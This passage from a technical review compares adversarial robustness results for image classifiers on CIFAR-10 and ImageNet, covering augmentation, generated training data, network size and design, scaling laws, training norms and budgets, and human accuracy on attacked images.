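The effects of augmentation transfer in an unusual pattern when training uses no generated images. The table shows the change in points relative to random cropping for networks that Li and Spratling trained in 2023 and Li and colleagues later tested.

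| Augmentation | WideResNet-34-10: L-infinity score | Dataset shift | Six attacks | ViT-B: L-infinity score | Dataset shift | Six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| CutMix | +1.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| TrivialAugment | +1.8 | +1.4 | +2.2 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| AutoAugment | +2.7 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.5 |
| IDBH | +3.1 | +1.4 | +2.1 | +4.5 | +3.2 | +3.2 |

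Every method except Cutout adds between 2 and 3.5 points against the unseen attacks, regardless of its effect on the L-infinity score. On the transformer, TrivialAugment adds 3 points but slightly lowers the L-infinity score, so someone choosing an augmentation by that score alone would have rejected it.

Changing colour and shape during training might prepare a network for the ReColor and StAdv attacks, which make similar changes. This can't fully explain the gains, because CutMix changes neither colour nor shape and helps about as much. The gains are smaller and less consistent under dataset shift, partly because AutoAugment and IDBH are associated with sudden losses of robustness under noise.

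### Retraining the same recipe for L2

The comparisons so far mostly concern model transfer, but extra training data also helps when researchers train a new network against L2 attacks. The figures below are for WideResNet-70-16 networks, each tested in the norm it was trained for.

| Change to the recipe | L-infinity score | L2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 million DDPM pictures | 57.1% to 63.6% | 74.5% to 78.3% |
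| Add 1 million DDPM pictures and CutMix | 57.1% to 64.2% | 74.5% to 80.4% |
| Add extra photographs | 57.2% to 65.9% | 74.5% to 80.5% |
| Go from 1 million to 50 million EDM pictures and train longer | 65.5% to 70.7% | 81.2% to 84.9% |

The L2 gains are smaller in percentage points, but L2-trained networks start with fewer errors. Training with a million DDPM images removes 15% of the errors under either attack. The other three changes remove a larger share under L2 than under L-infinity.

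In Li and colleagues' ranking of L2-trained networks, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 has the highest L2 score. It also ranks first under threat shift and under dataset shift, where it scores 60.8%. Wang and colleagues' much smaller WideResNet-28-10 has the second-highest L2 score, ahead of every larger network trained with extra photographs.

Generated images also improve certified accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack within the budget. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 points across four network designs. The best results were 41.78% for L-infinity at 8/255 and 69.05% for L2 at 36/255, a much smaller L2 budget than RobustBench's. Because the proof covers every attack within the budget, these gains can't come from networks that merely make adversarial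 images harder to find. The gains were largest for the networks with the widest gap between training and test accuracy, which is consistent with the images reducing overfitting.

By the same reasoning, generated images should help little where real images are plentiful, and Gowal and colleagues found this on ImageNet. Training with five million generated images raised a ResNet-152's accuracy under L-infinity attack from 44.4% to 45.3% and made no significant difference to a ResNet-50's.

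## Comparisons that change the size or type of network

Training a larger CIFAR-10 network with the same recipe raises robustness on shifted images along with the L-infinity score, at the usual rate, but barely changes accuracy under the six unseen attacks. The type of network matters more than its size for unseen attacks. On ImageNet, redesigning a network's first few layers can add 10 points of accuracy under L2 attack and almost none under L-infinity attack.

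### Why adversarial training needs large networks

Ordinary training only requires a classifier to put each training image on the right side of its decision boundary, while adversarial training requires the whole L-infinity cube around the image to be on that side. A simple boundary that separates the images may still cut through the corners of their cubes, which extend much further from the image than the faces do. If every two images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, their cubes don't overlap and some boundary avoids them all. But that boundary may have to bend around a huge number of corners, and a network needs many parameters to represent it.

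Bartoldson and colleagues found that their smallest WideResNet, with 6 million parameters, lacked the capacity to fit large sets of generated images well. Its loss stayed higher than expected from the trend in their other networks.

### One recipe at three sizes

Li and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained with the same recipe.

| Network | Parameters | L-infinity score | Robustness under dataset shift | Six-attack average |
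|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 60.88% | 38.54% | 33.63% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.33% | 41.01% | 34.12% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 million | 64.82% | 41.43% | 33.90% |

From the smallest network to the largest, the conversion rates are

$$\frac{41.43-38.54}{64.82-60.88} \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{33.90-33.63}{64.82-60.88} \approx 0.07$$

The rate for dataset shift is close to the 0.71 for the whole collection and the 0.76 for adding generated images. The rate for unseen attacks is far below the 0.47 found in both cases. Effective robustness therefore falls from +0.36 to −1.22 under threat shift but hardly changes under dataset shift. The largest network has a higher L-infinity score than the smallest but is about as easy to fool with unseen attacks.

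There is only one network of each size. If repeat runs vary by 0.4 points, the true rate for unseen attacks could easily be 0 or 0.2, but 0.47 would be surprising. Results from Wang and colleagues' two networks also suggest a low rate. Their WideResNet-70-16 scores 3.4 points higher than their WideResNet-28-10 against L-infinity attacks and only 0.6 points higher on the six attacks, though it was also trained on more generated images.

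Accuracy may also have fallen under some of the six attacks without the average showing it. If accuracy under the two norm attacks rose as it usually does with the L-infinity score, by two or three points each, accuracy under the other four must have fallen by nearly a point on average. Perhaps a larger network fits the changes used in training more closely without resisting others any better, while new training images help against many kinds of change. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

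The pattern may be specific to L-infinity training. In two pairs of L2-trained networks, one from Rebuffi and colleagues and one from Wang and colleagues, the larger network's L2 score was 1.3 to 1.6 points higher than the smaller one's, and its score on the six attacks it was not trained against was higher by about as much.

### Scaling laws for the L-infinity score

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the effect of size on the L-infinity score much more thoroughly. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came in seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54 (lower is better). They then fitted three formulas to the results. With its constants filled in, the simpler of the two that include image quality is

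$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the test loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is roughly 126 − 75L percent, and is usually about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

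The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and a tenfold larger network cuts it by 42%. The second is the loss due to limited data, and ten times as many images cut it by 41%. The third remains however large the network and dataset become. Better images shrink the third term but enlarge the second, so adding more images helps more when the images are good.

Image quality also affects how best to use extra compute. With high-quality images, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. With the lowest-quality images, the most efficient network size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of images as compute to the power 0.27. The formula above fits the lowest-quality images poorly, so the third formula accounts for low quality limiting the benefit of more data. All three formulas lead to similar recommendations for high-quality images.

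With perfect images and unlimited size and data, only the constant 0.48 remains, which corresponds to 90% accuracy, close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for humans. With the best generator in the study, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84%. The group estimates that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

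The formula is accurate enough to be useful. It predicts about 74% for their record network, which has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, including repeats. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula also predicts a gain of 3.4 points when a network grows from 36 million to 415 million parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues' networks gained 3.9 points, although with a different recipe.

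By this formula, an infinitely large network trained on the same images as the record network would score only about 4 points higher. By the same formula, the larger network accounts for only 0.3 of the 3 points between the 2023 and 2024 records, and additional images account for most of the rest. The 2024 network's gain may therefore carry over to unseen attacks at roughly the rate for generated data, rather than the much lower rate for network size.

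Bartoldson and colleagues measured robustness only on CIFAR-10 and only against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. Their scaling study therefore can't confirm whether the gains carry over to L2 attacks, corruptions or natural shifts, and the predicted plateau near 90% applies only to the L-infinity score. They also used only WideResNets, and suggest testing whether transformers scale in the same way.

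### Larger networks on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also tested two series of ImageNet networks. The table shows the gain in points at each step up in size.

| Step | Parameters | L-infinity score | Robustness under dataset shift | Six-attack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | 26 to 45 million | +7.7 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 | 45 to 60 million | +3.9 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
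| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B | 50 to 89 million | +3.6 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L | 89 to 198 million | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

(ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet. Its first layers are also modified here.)

In both the ResNet and ConvNeXt series, the last increase in size adds almost no robustness to unseen attacks, as on CIFAR-10. Over the whole series, the conversion rate for unseen attacks is 0.30 for the ResNets and 0.22 for the ConvNeXts, well below the slope of about 0.56 for all the ImageNet networks. But the rate for the first increase in ResNet size is 0.40, so larger networks can still bring useful gains if the starting network is weak.

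Under dataset shift, the ConvNeXts gain 0.72 points for each point gained on the original test set and move above the trend line, while the ResNets gain 0.42 and fall further below it. Li and colleagues conclude that larger networks have higher effective robustness under dataset shift, but they base this on an average of these two series and the CIFAR-10 one, and that average rises by only 0.2 points.

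Separate results for each norm are more informative than the six-attack average. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, then tested them with AutoAttack at that budget, an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. They also tested networks from other groups, including the XCiT and RobArch networks discussed below.

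| Design | Parameters | L-infinity gain | L2 gain | L1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 50 to 89 million | +2.0 | +4.7 | +4.2 |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 50 to 89 million | +2.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| ViT | 39 to 87 million | +2.8 | +3.1 | +3.9 |
| ViT, convolutional stem | 40 to 87 million | +3.8 | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| XCiT | 26 to 104 million | +5.8 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| RobArch | 26 to 104 million | +4.8 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

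(ViT is the standard vision transformer, and XCiT is a variant of it.)

The gain under L-infinity attack is a poor predictor of the gains under L2 and L1 attack. Larger ViTs gain about as much under all three, but the larger RobArch network gains nearly 5 points under L-infinity attack and nothing under L2 or L1. The small losses could be due to chance, since each score comes from 5,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The larger ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem also has an extra layer in the stem, so size isn't the only difference.

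In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, model size seems to matter more than the amount of training data. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4% lower attack success rate, about four times the effect of a tenfold increase in data. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results, because the study used no gradient-based attacks and its models differed in much more than size.

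### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers resist unseen attacks better than expected from their L-infinity scores. Li and colleagues compared four ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Swin is a transformer that mostly relates nearby image patches to each other. The last two columns give the distance in points from the fitted lines.

| Network | L-infinity score | Robustness under dataset shift | Six-attack average | Distance from line, dataset shift | Distance from line, threat shift |
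|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.62% | 14.13% | 17.23% | −1.26 | −3.47 |
| ViT-B | 45.90% | 18.01% | 22.95% | +1.51 | +0.98 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.02% | 21.74% | 26.97% | +0.33 | −0.63 |
| Swin-B | 56.26% | 21.45% | 27.02% | −0.07 | −0.72 |

ViT-B has the highest effective robustness under both kinds of shift, but it is a worse choice than ConvNeXt-B or Swin-B. Their L-infinity scores are 10 points higher, so they outperform it by more than 3 points under dataset shift and 4 points on the six attacks.

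Better training removes most of that disadvantage. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with a convolutional stem scores 54.7% under L-infinity attack, 1.5 points less than their equivalent ConvNeXt-B, but the ViT leads by 7.2 points under L2 attack and 8.7 under L1. In Li and colleagues' tests, the two are equally robust under dataset shift, and the ViT leads by 1.1 points on the six attacks.

Some evidence from CIFAR-10 supports this. Li and colleagues tested a ViT-B and a WideResNet-34-10 with each of six kinds of data augmentation. With every augmentation, the ViT had a lower L-infinity score, by 5.7 points on average, but a higher six-attack average, by 1.9 points. It was also always less robust under dataset shift, but by only 1.9 points on average, about half the gap expected from its lower L-infinity score. Transformers often need their own training settings, so the design may not be the only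 cause of these differences.

These ViTs score at most 52% under L-infinity attack, far below the 75% that Wu and colleagues' transformer reached in 2025. If the advantage persists at that level, their transformer should do better against unseen attacks than expected from its L-infinity score. Running the six attacks on it would show whether it does.

### Redesigned layers

Singh and colleagues' networks use a convolutional stem, a small change that can matter a lot. Standard ViTs and ConvNeXts begin by cutting an image into separate square patches and turning each patch into a list of numbers. A convolutional stem replaces this step with a few layers of small filters that shrink the image gradually, and it adds very few parameters.

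The first three rows below compare networks with and without the stem after 50 epochs of basic training. The last row repeats the ConvNeXt comparison with better initialisation, heavy augmentation and 300 epochs of training.

| Network | L-infinity score | L2 score | L1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% to 37.6% | 28.9% to 40.2% | 8.8% to 18.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% to 33.5% | 20.8% to 40.0% | 4.0% to 23.8% |
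| ViT-S | 31.8% to 34.4% | 35.5% to 39.2% | 15.1% to 20.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, full training | 48.6% to 49.5% | 38.0% to 48.4% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

(The isotropic ConvNeXt keeps the same resolution throughout, as a ViT does.)

The stem barely changes a ConvNeXt-T's L-infinity score but has a larger effect on its L2 score. The version with the stem and only basic training has a higher L2 score than the fully trained version without it, even though its L-infinity score is 11 points lower.

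The stem also affects whether gains from other changes carry over to L2 attacks. Without the stem, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's L-infinity score by 4.9 points but lowered its L2 score by 4.3. With the stem, it raised both by more than 5 points. Results from one design may therefore not show even whether a change that improves L-infinity robustness will raise or lower L2 robustness in another.

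Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps so much. They also tested the reverse change in InternImage, which already has a convolutional stem. Replacing that stem with patches left L-infinity robustness intact but reduced L2 and L1 robustness.

Redesigned residual networks can also gain more on unseen attacks than on the one used in training. RobArch-S is a ResNet-like network with 26 million parameters, about as many as a ResNet-50. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it beats an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 10.9 points under L-infinity attack, 21.0 under L2 and 11.6 under L1. Different groups trained the two models, so some of the gain may come from differences in training. On CIFAR-10, the redesigned RobustResNet has no such advantage. It lies on Li and colleagues' line for dataset shift and about 2 points below their line for unseen attacks, much like ordinary WideResNets with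 similar L-infinity scores.

### A wider test of fine-tuned networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the largest recent comparison of network designs, favours convolutional networks. It covers 40 pretrained networks, with 5 million to 90 million parameters, adapted to six small image datasets. All adversarial training used L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. The tests used unaltered images, common corruptions, and L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks.

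After 50 epochs of training all the weights, larger networks did better overall, and a convolutional network ranked first on each of the six datasets. This is consistent with ViTs' high effective robustness, because the ranking is based on accuracy on all five tests, while effective robustness only compares networks with the same L-infinity score. Convolutional networks may also have done better because the datasets are small.

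The study also measured how similarly the five tests rank the networks. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests, ignoring its sign, was 0.61 for small networks, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.85 for large ones. An L-infinity score may therefore be a better guide to other tests when the networks are large. But the correlations may be higher for large networks only because their scores covered a wider range. On one of the six datasets, the small networks had the highest average correlation.

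## Experiments that change the training norm or budget

A small CIFAR-10 network trained with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 is 9 percentage points more accurate on corrupted images than the same network trained with the leaderboard's budget of 8/255. Against attacks not defined by a norm, training with 8/255 works better than training with smaller budgets, but networks trained on other kinds of attack often do better still.

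### The best budget for corrupted images

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 models with different attack budgets and tested each on CIFAR-10-C without adversarial attacks. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and the L2 budgets from 0.01 to 1. The best L-infinity budget was 1/255, an eighth of the one RobustBench uses, and the best L2 budget was 0.1, a fifth of the RobustBench value.

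| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| L-infinity attacks, 8/255 | Not reported | 73.8% |
| L-infinity attacks, 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| L2 attacks, 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 93.2% | 85.0% |

At 8/255, adversarial training gave slightly lower corruption accuracy than normal training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the loss of ordinary accuracy at larger budgets, which fits the close link between ordinary and corruption accuracy across published networks. Training on generated images raises both the L-infinity score and corruption accuracy, while a larger budget raises the L-infinity score, up to a point, but lowers corruption accuracy.

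Corruption accuracy after training at 8/255 depends on the network. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet reached 80.9%, well above normal training, and Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference in results to network design and training settings. Rebuffi and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, trained at 8/255 with far more data, reaches 82.8%. This is almost the same as the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 with no extra data, so a larger network and more data can make up for an unsuitable budget. A large network trained with generated images at 1/255 or 2/255 might do much better on corruptions than any of these, but its L-infinity score would be poor.

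Kireev and colleagues chose the best budgets using the same 15 corruptions they tested on, which could overstate the gains. Choosing them on a separate set of corruptions gave the same result. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gains from the best budgets were much smaller. Normal training reached 47.5%, compared with 47.7% for L-infinity and 48.4% for L2.

Adversarial training at small budgets also made the networks' confidence more reliable. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, calibration error (the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) fell from 16.6% to 10.8% with L-infinity training and to 10.5% with L2 training.

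### Comparison with Gaussian noise

Adding noise to training images is cheaper than attacking them, and whether it works better depends on how many images get it. The reason is geometric. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has almost the same L2 length:

$$\|\text{noise}\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{3072}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma = 0.05 \;\text{ gives }\; 2.8$$

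A network trained only on noisy images never sees the original photographs, only versions that all lie at about the same distance from them. Kireev and colleagues found that such a network's loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half of the training images clean largely fixed this on CIFAR-10 and raised corruption accuracy by 4.5 points, even though the best noise level was then twice as high. On ImageNet-100, the same change raised corruption accuracy from 46.7% to 55.2%, compared with 48.4% for L2 training.

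Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, because the attacker can choose any change up to the budget. Mixing clean images into adversarial training made little difference.

Noise training has an unfair advantage in this comparison because three of the 15 test corruptions are kinds of noise. Adding noise to every training image improved accuracy on noise corruptions but lowered it on weather and digital corruptions. L2 training improved average accuracy in all four corruption families, though accuracy on fog and contrast fell, as it did with every method compared.

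Neither is the best way to prepare for corruptions. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, reached 88.6% accuracy on corrupted images with a penalty for inconsistent answers, and adding a form of adversarial training raised this only to 89.6%. Li and colleagues tested one network from this group and measured an L-infinity score of 0.1%.

### Larger L-infinity budgets and unforeseen attacks

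Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) provide the main evidence on attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks at one of several budgets. To measure breadth, they tested networks on six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. The fog and snow attacks let the attacker design the worst possible haze or snowfall, and the Gabor attack covers the image with striped noise.

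Kang and colleagues scored each network relative to networks trained on the attack being tested, as MultiRobustBench does. For each attack, they added up the network's accuracy at six strengths and divided the total by the best that ResNet-50s trained on that attack achieved. They call this percentage the UAR. The last column below averages it over the six attacks.

| L-infinity training budget | Ordinary accuracy | L-infinity UAR | L2 UAR | Average over six unseen attacks |
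|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Increasing the training budget up to 4/255 improves robustness to all the attacks tested. Raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 adds 10.5 points against L-infinity attacks but nothing against the unseen attacks. Raising it to 16/255 adds another 6.5 points against L-infinity attacks, but robustness falls by 4.7 points against the unseen attacks and 12 points against L2 attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that large budgets make a network fit L-infinity changes and generalise less well.

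Lower ordinary accuracy can't fully explain why the L-infinity networks do worse than the L2-trained ones on the same six attacks. An L2-trained network with 68.3% ordinary accuracy averages 50.5 on these attacks, while the L-infinity network with 70.8% averages 31.8. The best L2-trained network averages 50.7, more than 8 points above the best L-infinity one.

These numbers are not directly comparable to leaderboard scores. The L-infinity column covers test budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, which favours networks trained for strong attacks. The attacker aims for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. During training, the budget for each batch was drawn at random between zero and the maximum, so a network labelled "8/255" was trained at about 4/255 on average. The point at which breadth starts to fall could easily differ under standard training on CIFAR-10.

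### The later version of the study

In the 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced most of this benchmark. They kept the elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor attacks and added four that respectively overlay wood-grain rings, overlay coloured polygons, shift the colour channels in horizontal bars, and make the image blocky. The new measure is plain accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks at one medium strength. People labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals.

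The new results for ResNet-50s on the full ImageNet dataset show no decline. Accuracy on the eight attacks is 1.6% with normal training and rises to 6.4%, 7.9% and 10.0% at L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table stops at 8/255, so it doesn't test the earlier claim about 16/255 and 32/255. The two versions differ only on the step from 4/255 to 8/255, where accuracy rises by 2.1 points in the new results but doesn't rise in the earlier ones.

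CIFAR-10 results in the later version are more relevant to the leaderboard. All the networks below are WideResNet-28-10s trained against L-infinity attacks.

| Training budget and data | Ordinary accuracy | Average over eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| 4/255, with PixMix augmentation | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| 8/255, with PixMix augmentation | 87.1% | 47.4% |
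| 50 million generated images (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 92.4% | 51.5% |

Doubling the training budget to 8/255 adds 4.1 points against unforeseen attacks, or 2.3 points when training also uses PixMix. So there is no sign that the leaderboard's budget is too large for unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, although it is too large for corruptions. PixMix helps more than the larger budget, as other augmentations did in Li and colleagues' tests.

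The last row is evidence that leaderboard gains can carry over to other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues list that network's budget as 4/255, but Wang and colleagues trained theirs at 8/255, so the label is probably wrong. Whichever budget is right, the network beats the one trained on real images alone by at least 10 points on eight attacks that neither was trained against. Generated data probably accounts for most of this gain, although Wang and colleagues' recipe also differs in other ways.

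Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L-infinity training because their best L2-trained ImageNet ResNet-50 averages 13.9% across eight attacks, while the L-infinity one averages 10.0%. This advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the L2 network scores 39.7% and the L-infinity network 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L2 network scores 10.2% and the L-infinity network 10.4%.

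A model can do well on this test without a high L-infinity score. ConvNeXt-V2-large, trained on more images without any attacks, averages 19.2% but scores 0.0% against L-infinity attacks at 4/255. DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, has the highest average of all, 27.7%. Stronger versions of the eight unseen attacks, which use plain PGD, might lower that average a lot. At L-infinity 4/255, plain PGD leaves DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy, but the first two attacks in AutoAttack reduce that to 0.0%.

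Adversarial training also helps only when the attacker optimises the change to the image. On random versions of the eight attacks, a normally trained ResNet-50 is 55.2% accurate, compared with 40.6% for the network adversarially trained with the L-infinity norm and 43.2% for the one trained with L2. ImageNet corruptions show the same pattern.

### Perceptual adversarial training and variation regularisation

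Some methods drop the norm on pixel values and try to cover every change too small for people to notice. Perceptual adversarial training (Laidlaw et al.) limits the attack by LPIPS, the distance between a network's internal responses to two images. Shifting the whole image slightly can change many pixel values a lot but changes these responses much less, so LPIPS training can include spatial changes that an L-infinity budget forbids.

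Perceptual training greatly lowers a network's score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The perceptually trained ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues tested scores about 20 points below an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18. Of the four non-norm attacks in that test, only StAdv and ReColor measure generalisation, because the other two use LPIPS, the same distance used in perceptual training. Dai and colleagues provide some evidence that perceptual training generalises to StAdv, since a perceptually trained network has the best average score against it among their 16 networks.

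None of Kaufmann and colleagues' eight attacks appears in perceptual training, and against them its advantage is small. These are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Average over eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, 4800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

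Perceptual training beats L-infinity training by 8.7 points but beats L2 training by only 1.2 points. The paper's main text gives a larger gain over L2 training because it uses an L2 baseline of 22.6% instead of the 25.0% in the full results.

Variation regularisation, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022, can be added to any kind of adversarial training. With h for the network's responses, and x′ and x″ for two altered versions of an image, the training loss becomes

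$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \max_{x',\,x''} \|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$$

The idea is that a network whose responses vary little within the training budget should also change slowly just outside it. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding the penalty to L-infinity training improved robustness to non-norm attacks that the network had not trained on. It barely lowered the L-infinity score but lowered ordinary accuracy a lot. Combined with perceptual training in the table above, the penalty adds 3.3 points against unseen attacks and lowers ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, notes that a larger λ increases both the gain in robustness and the loss in ordinary accuracy.

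Generated images also raise the average score in perceptual training, but not the worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues added a million of them to a ResNet-18's training data, its average score over all their attacks rose to 69.1, higher than any entry on their leaderboard. They used weaker norm attacks for this experiment, which slightly favors the ResNet-18 in that comparison. Larger ResNets generally had lower average and worst-case scores than smaller ones, which fits the finding that network size does little for robustness to unseen attacks.

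For accuracy on corrupted images, the choice of budget matters more than the use of a perceptual distance. Fast perceptual training reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10-C, below plain L2 training at 83.4%. Kireev and colleagues' version alters the network's internal responses directly instead of searching for an image that produces them. It reached 84.1% and took 1.8 hours to train, compared with 9.4 hours for fast perceptual training.

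### Training on several norms

A network that resists L-infinity attacks can still fail badly against attacks in another norm. *Auto-ART* reports that, for its ten RobustBench networks, scores averaged over several norms were on average 12.3 points lower than L-infinity scores, and worst-norm scores were 23.5 points lower. The L-infinity-trained networks among them were weakest against L1 attacks, as in Scionis and colleagues' tests.

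The obvious remedy is to train on several norms at once. Researchers usually judge the result by union accuracy, the share of images a network labels correctly under every attack. This can't be higher than the network's accuracy in its worst norm. Some loss in each norm is likely because robustness in different norms conflicts in theory, but Tramèr and Boneh's network lost only 5 points against L-infinity attacks and gained 46 against L1.

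Later methods try to reduce that loss:

- Maini, Wong and Kolter's MSD (2020) works out an attack step in each norm and takes whichever raises the loss most, so one attack can combine several norms.
- Croce and Hein's method retrains an existing robust network for a few epochs on L1 and L-infinity attacks only, relying on the geometry to cover L2.
- RAMP, from Jiang and Singh, encourages a network to give similar outputs under attacks in different norms.
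- The Generalist method from Wang and colleagues, which averages copies of a network trained in different norms, gave an L-infinity score nearly 7 points higher than joint training did.

Work from 2026 raises union accuracy further, but it remains low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of expert networks and reaches a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.8%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to Jiang and Singh's framework, and reports the best union accuracy so far for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at two sets of budgets. Both papers test on the same norms they use in training, so the gains show better balance between known attacks but provide little evidence about robustness to new ones.

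Results on attacks not used in training are mixed. Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 networks on L-infinity and L2 attacks together. Compared with training on L-infinity alone at 8/255, adding L2 attacks lowered the score against L-infinity attacks by 2.6 points and raised it on the six unseen attacks by 8.6. But training on L2 alone did about as well as joint training, averaging 50.7 against 50.8, with half the computation. Training on L-infinity and L1 together did worse than training on L1 alone, even against L-infinity attacks.

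On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues got a better result from Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to add during training on three norms. Its network averages 51.1% on their eight unseen attacks, compared with 39.8% for an L-infinity network. The paper's main text gives a 30-point gain, but that is over a much weaker L2 network. Some of the 11-point gain probably comes from extra training photographs. The network's ordinary accuracy, 88.9%, matches that of a version in Dai and colleagues' benchmark that used them. In that benchmark, the extra photographs raised the average score from 63.5 to 67.8.

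L-infinity training still has an advantage as a starting point. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, trained it further on individual attacks from a set of 21, and measured the effect on the others. Further training on norm attacks improved resistance to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or orientation, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance to norm attacks. Across all pairs of attacks, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

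### How well people do at 8/255

The value of another leaderboard point also depends on whether the attacked images still match their labels. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the three people and GPT-4 marked each answer as high or low confidence. The people then labelled the original versions of the 2,629 images that the 2024 record network had misclassified under attack.

The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. The estimate of 90.46% for the whole test set is optimistic, because it assumes that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 attacked images. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and an attacker who targeted people directly would presumably fool them more often.

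Accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that people also mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the originals. About 3 or 4 of the missing 9.5 points are therefore due to tiny photographs that were hard to recognise even before the attack, and the rest are due to the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network chose the same wrong class as most of the participants, so the attack had apparently made the image look like that class. The rest had become too ambiguous to recognise. On the valid images alone, average human accuracy was 96.46% by the same calculation.

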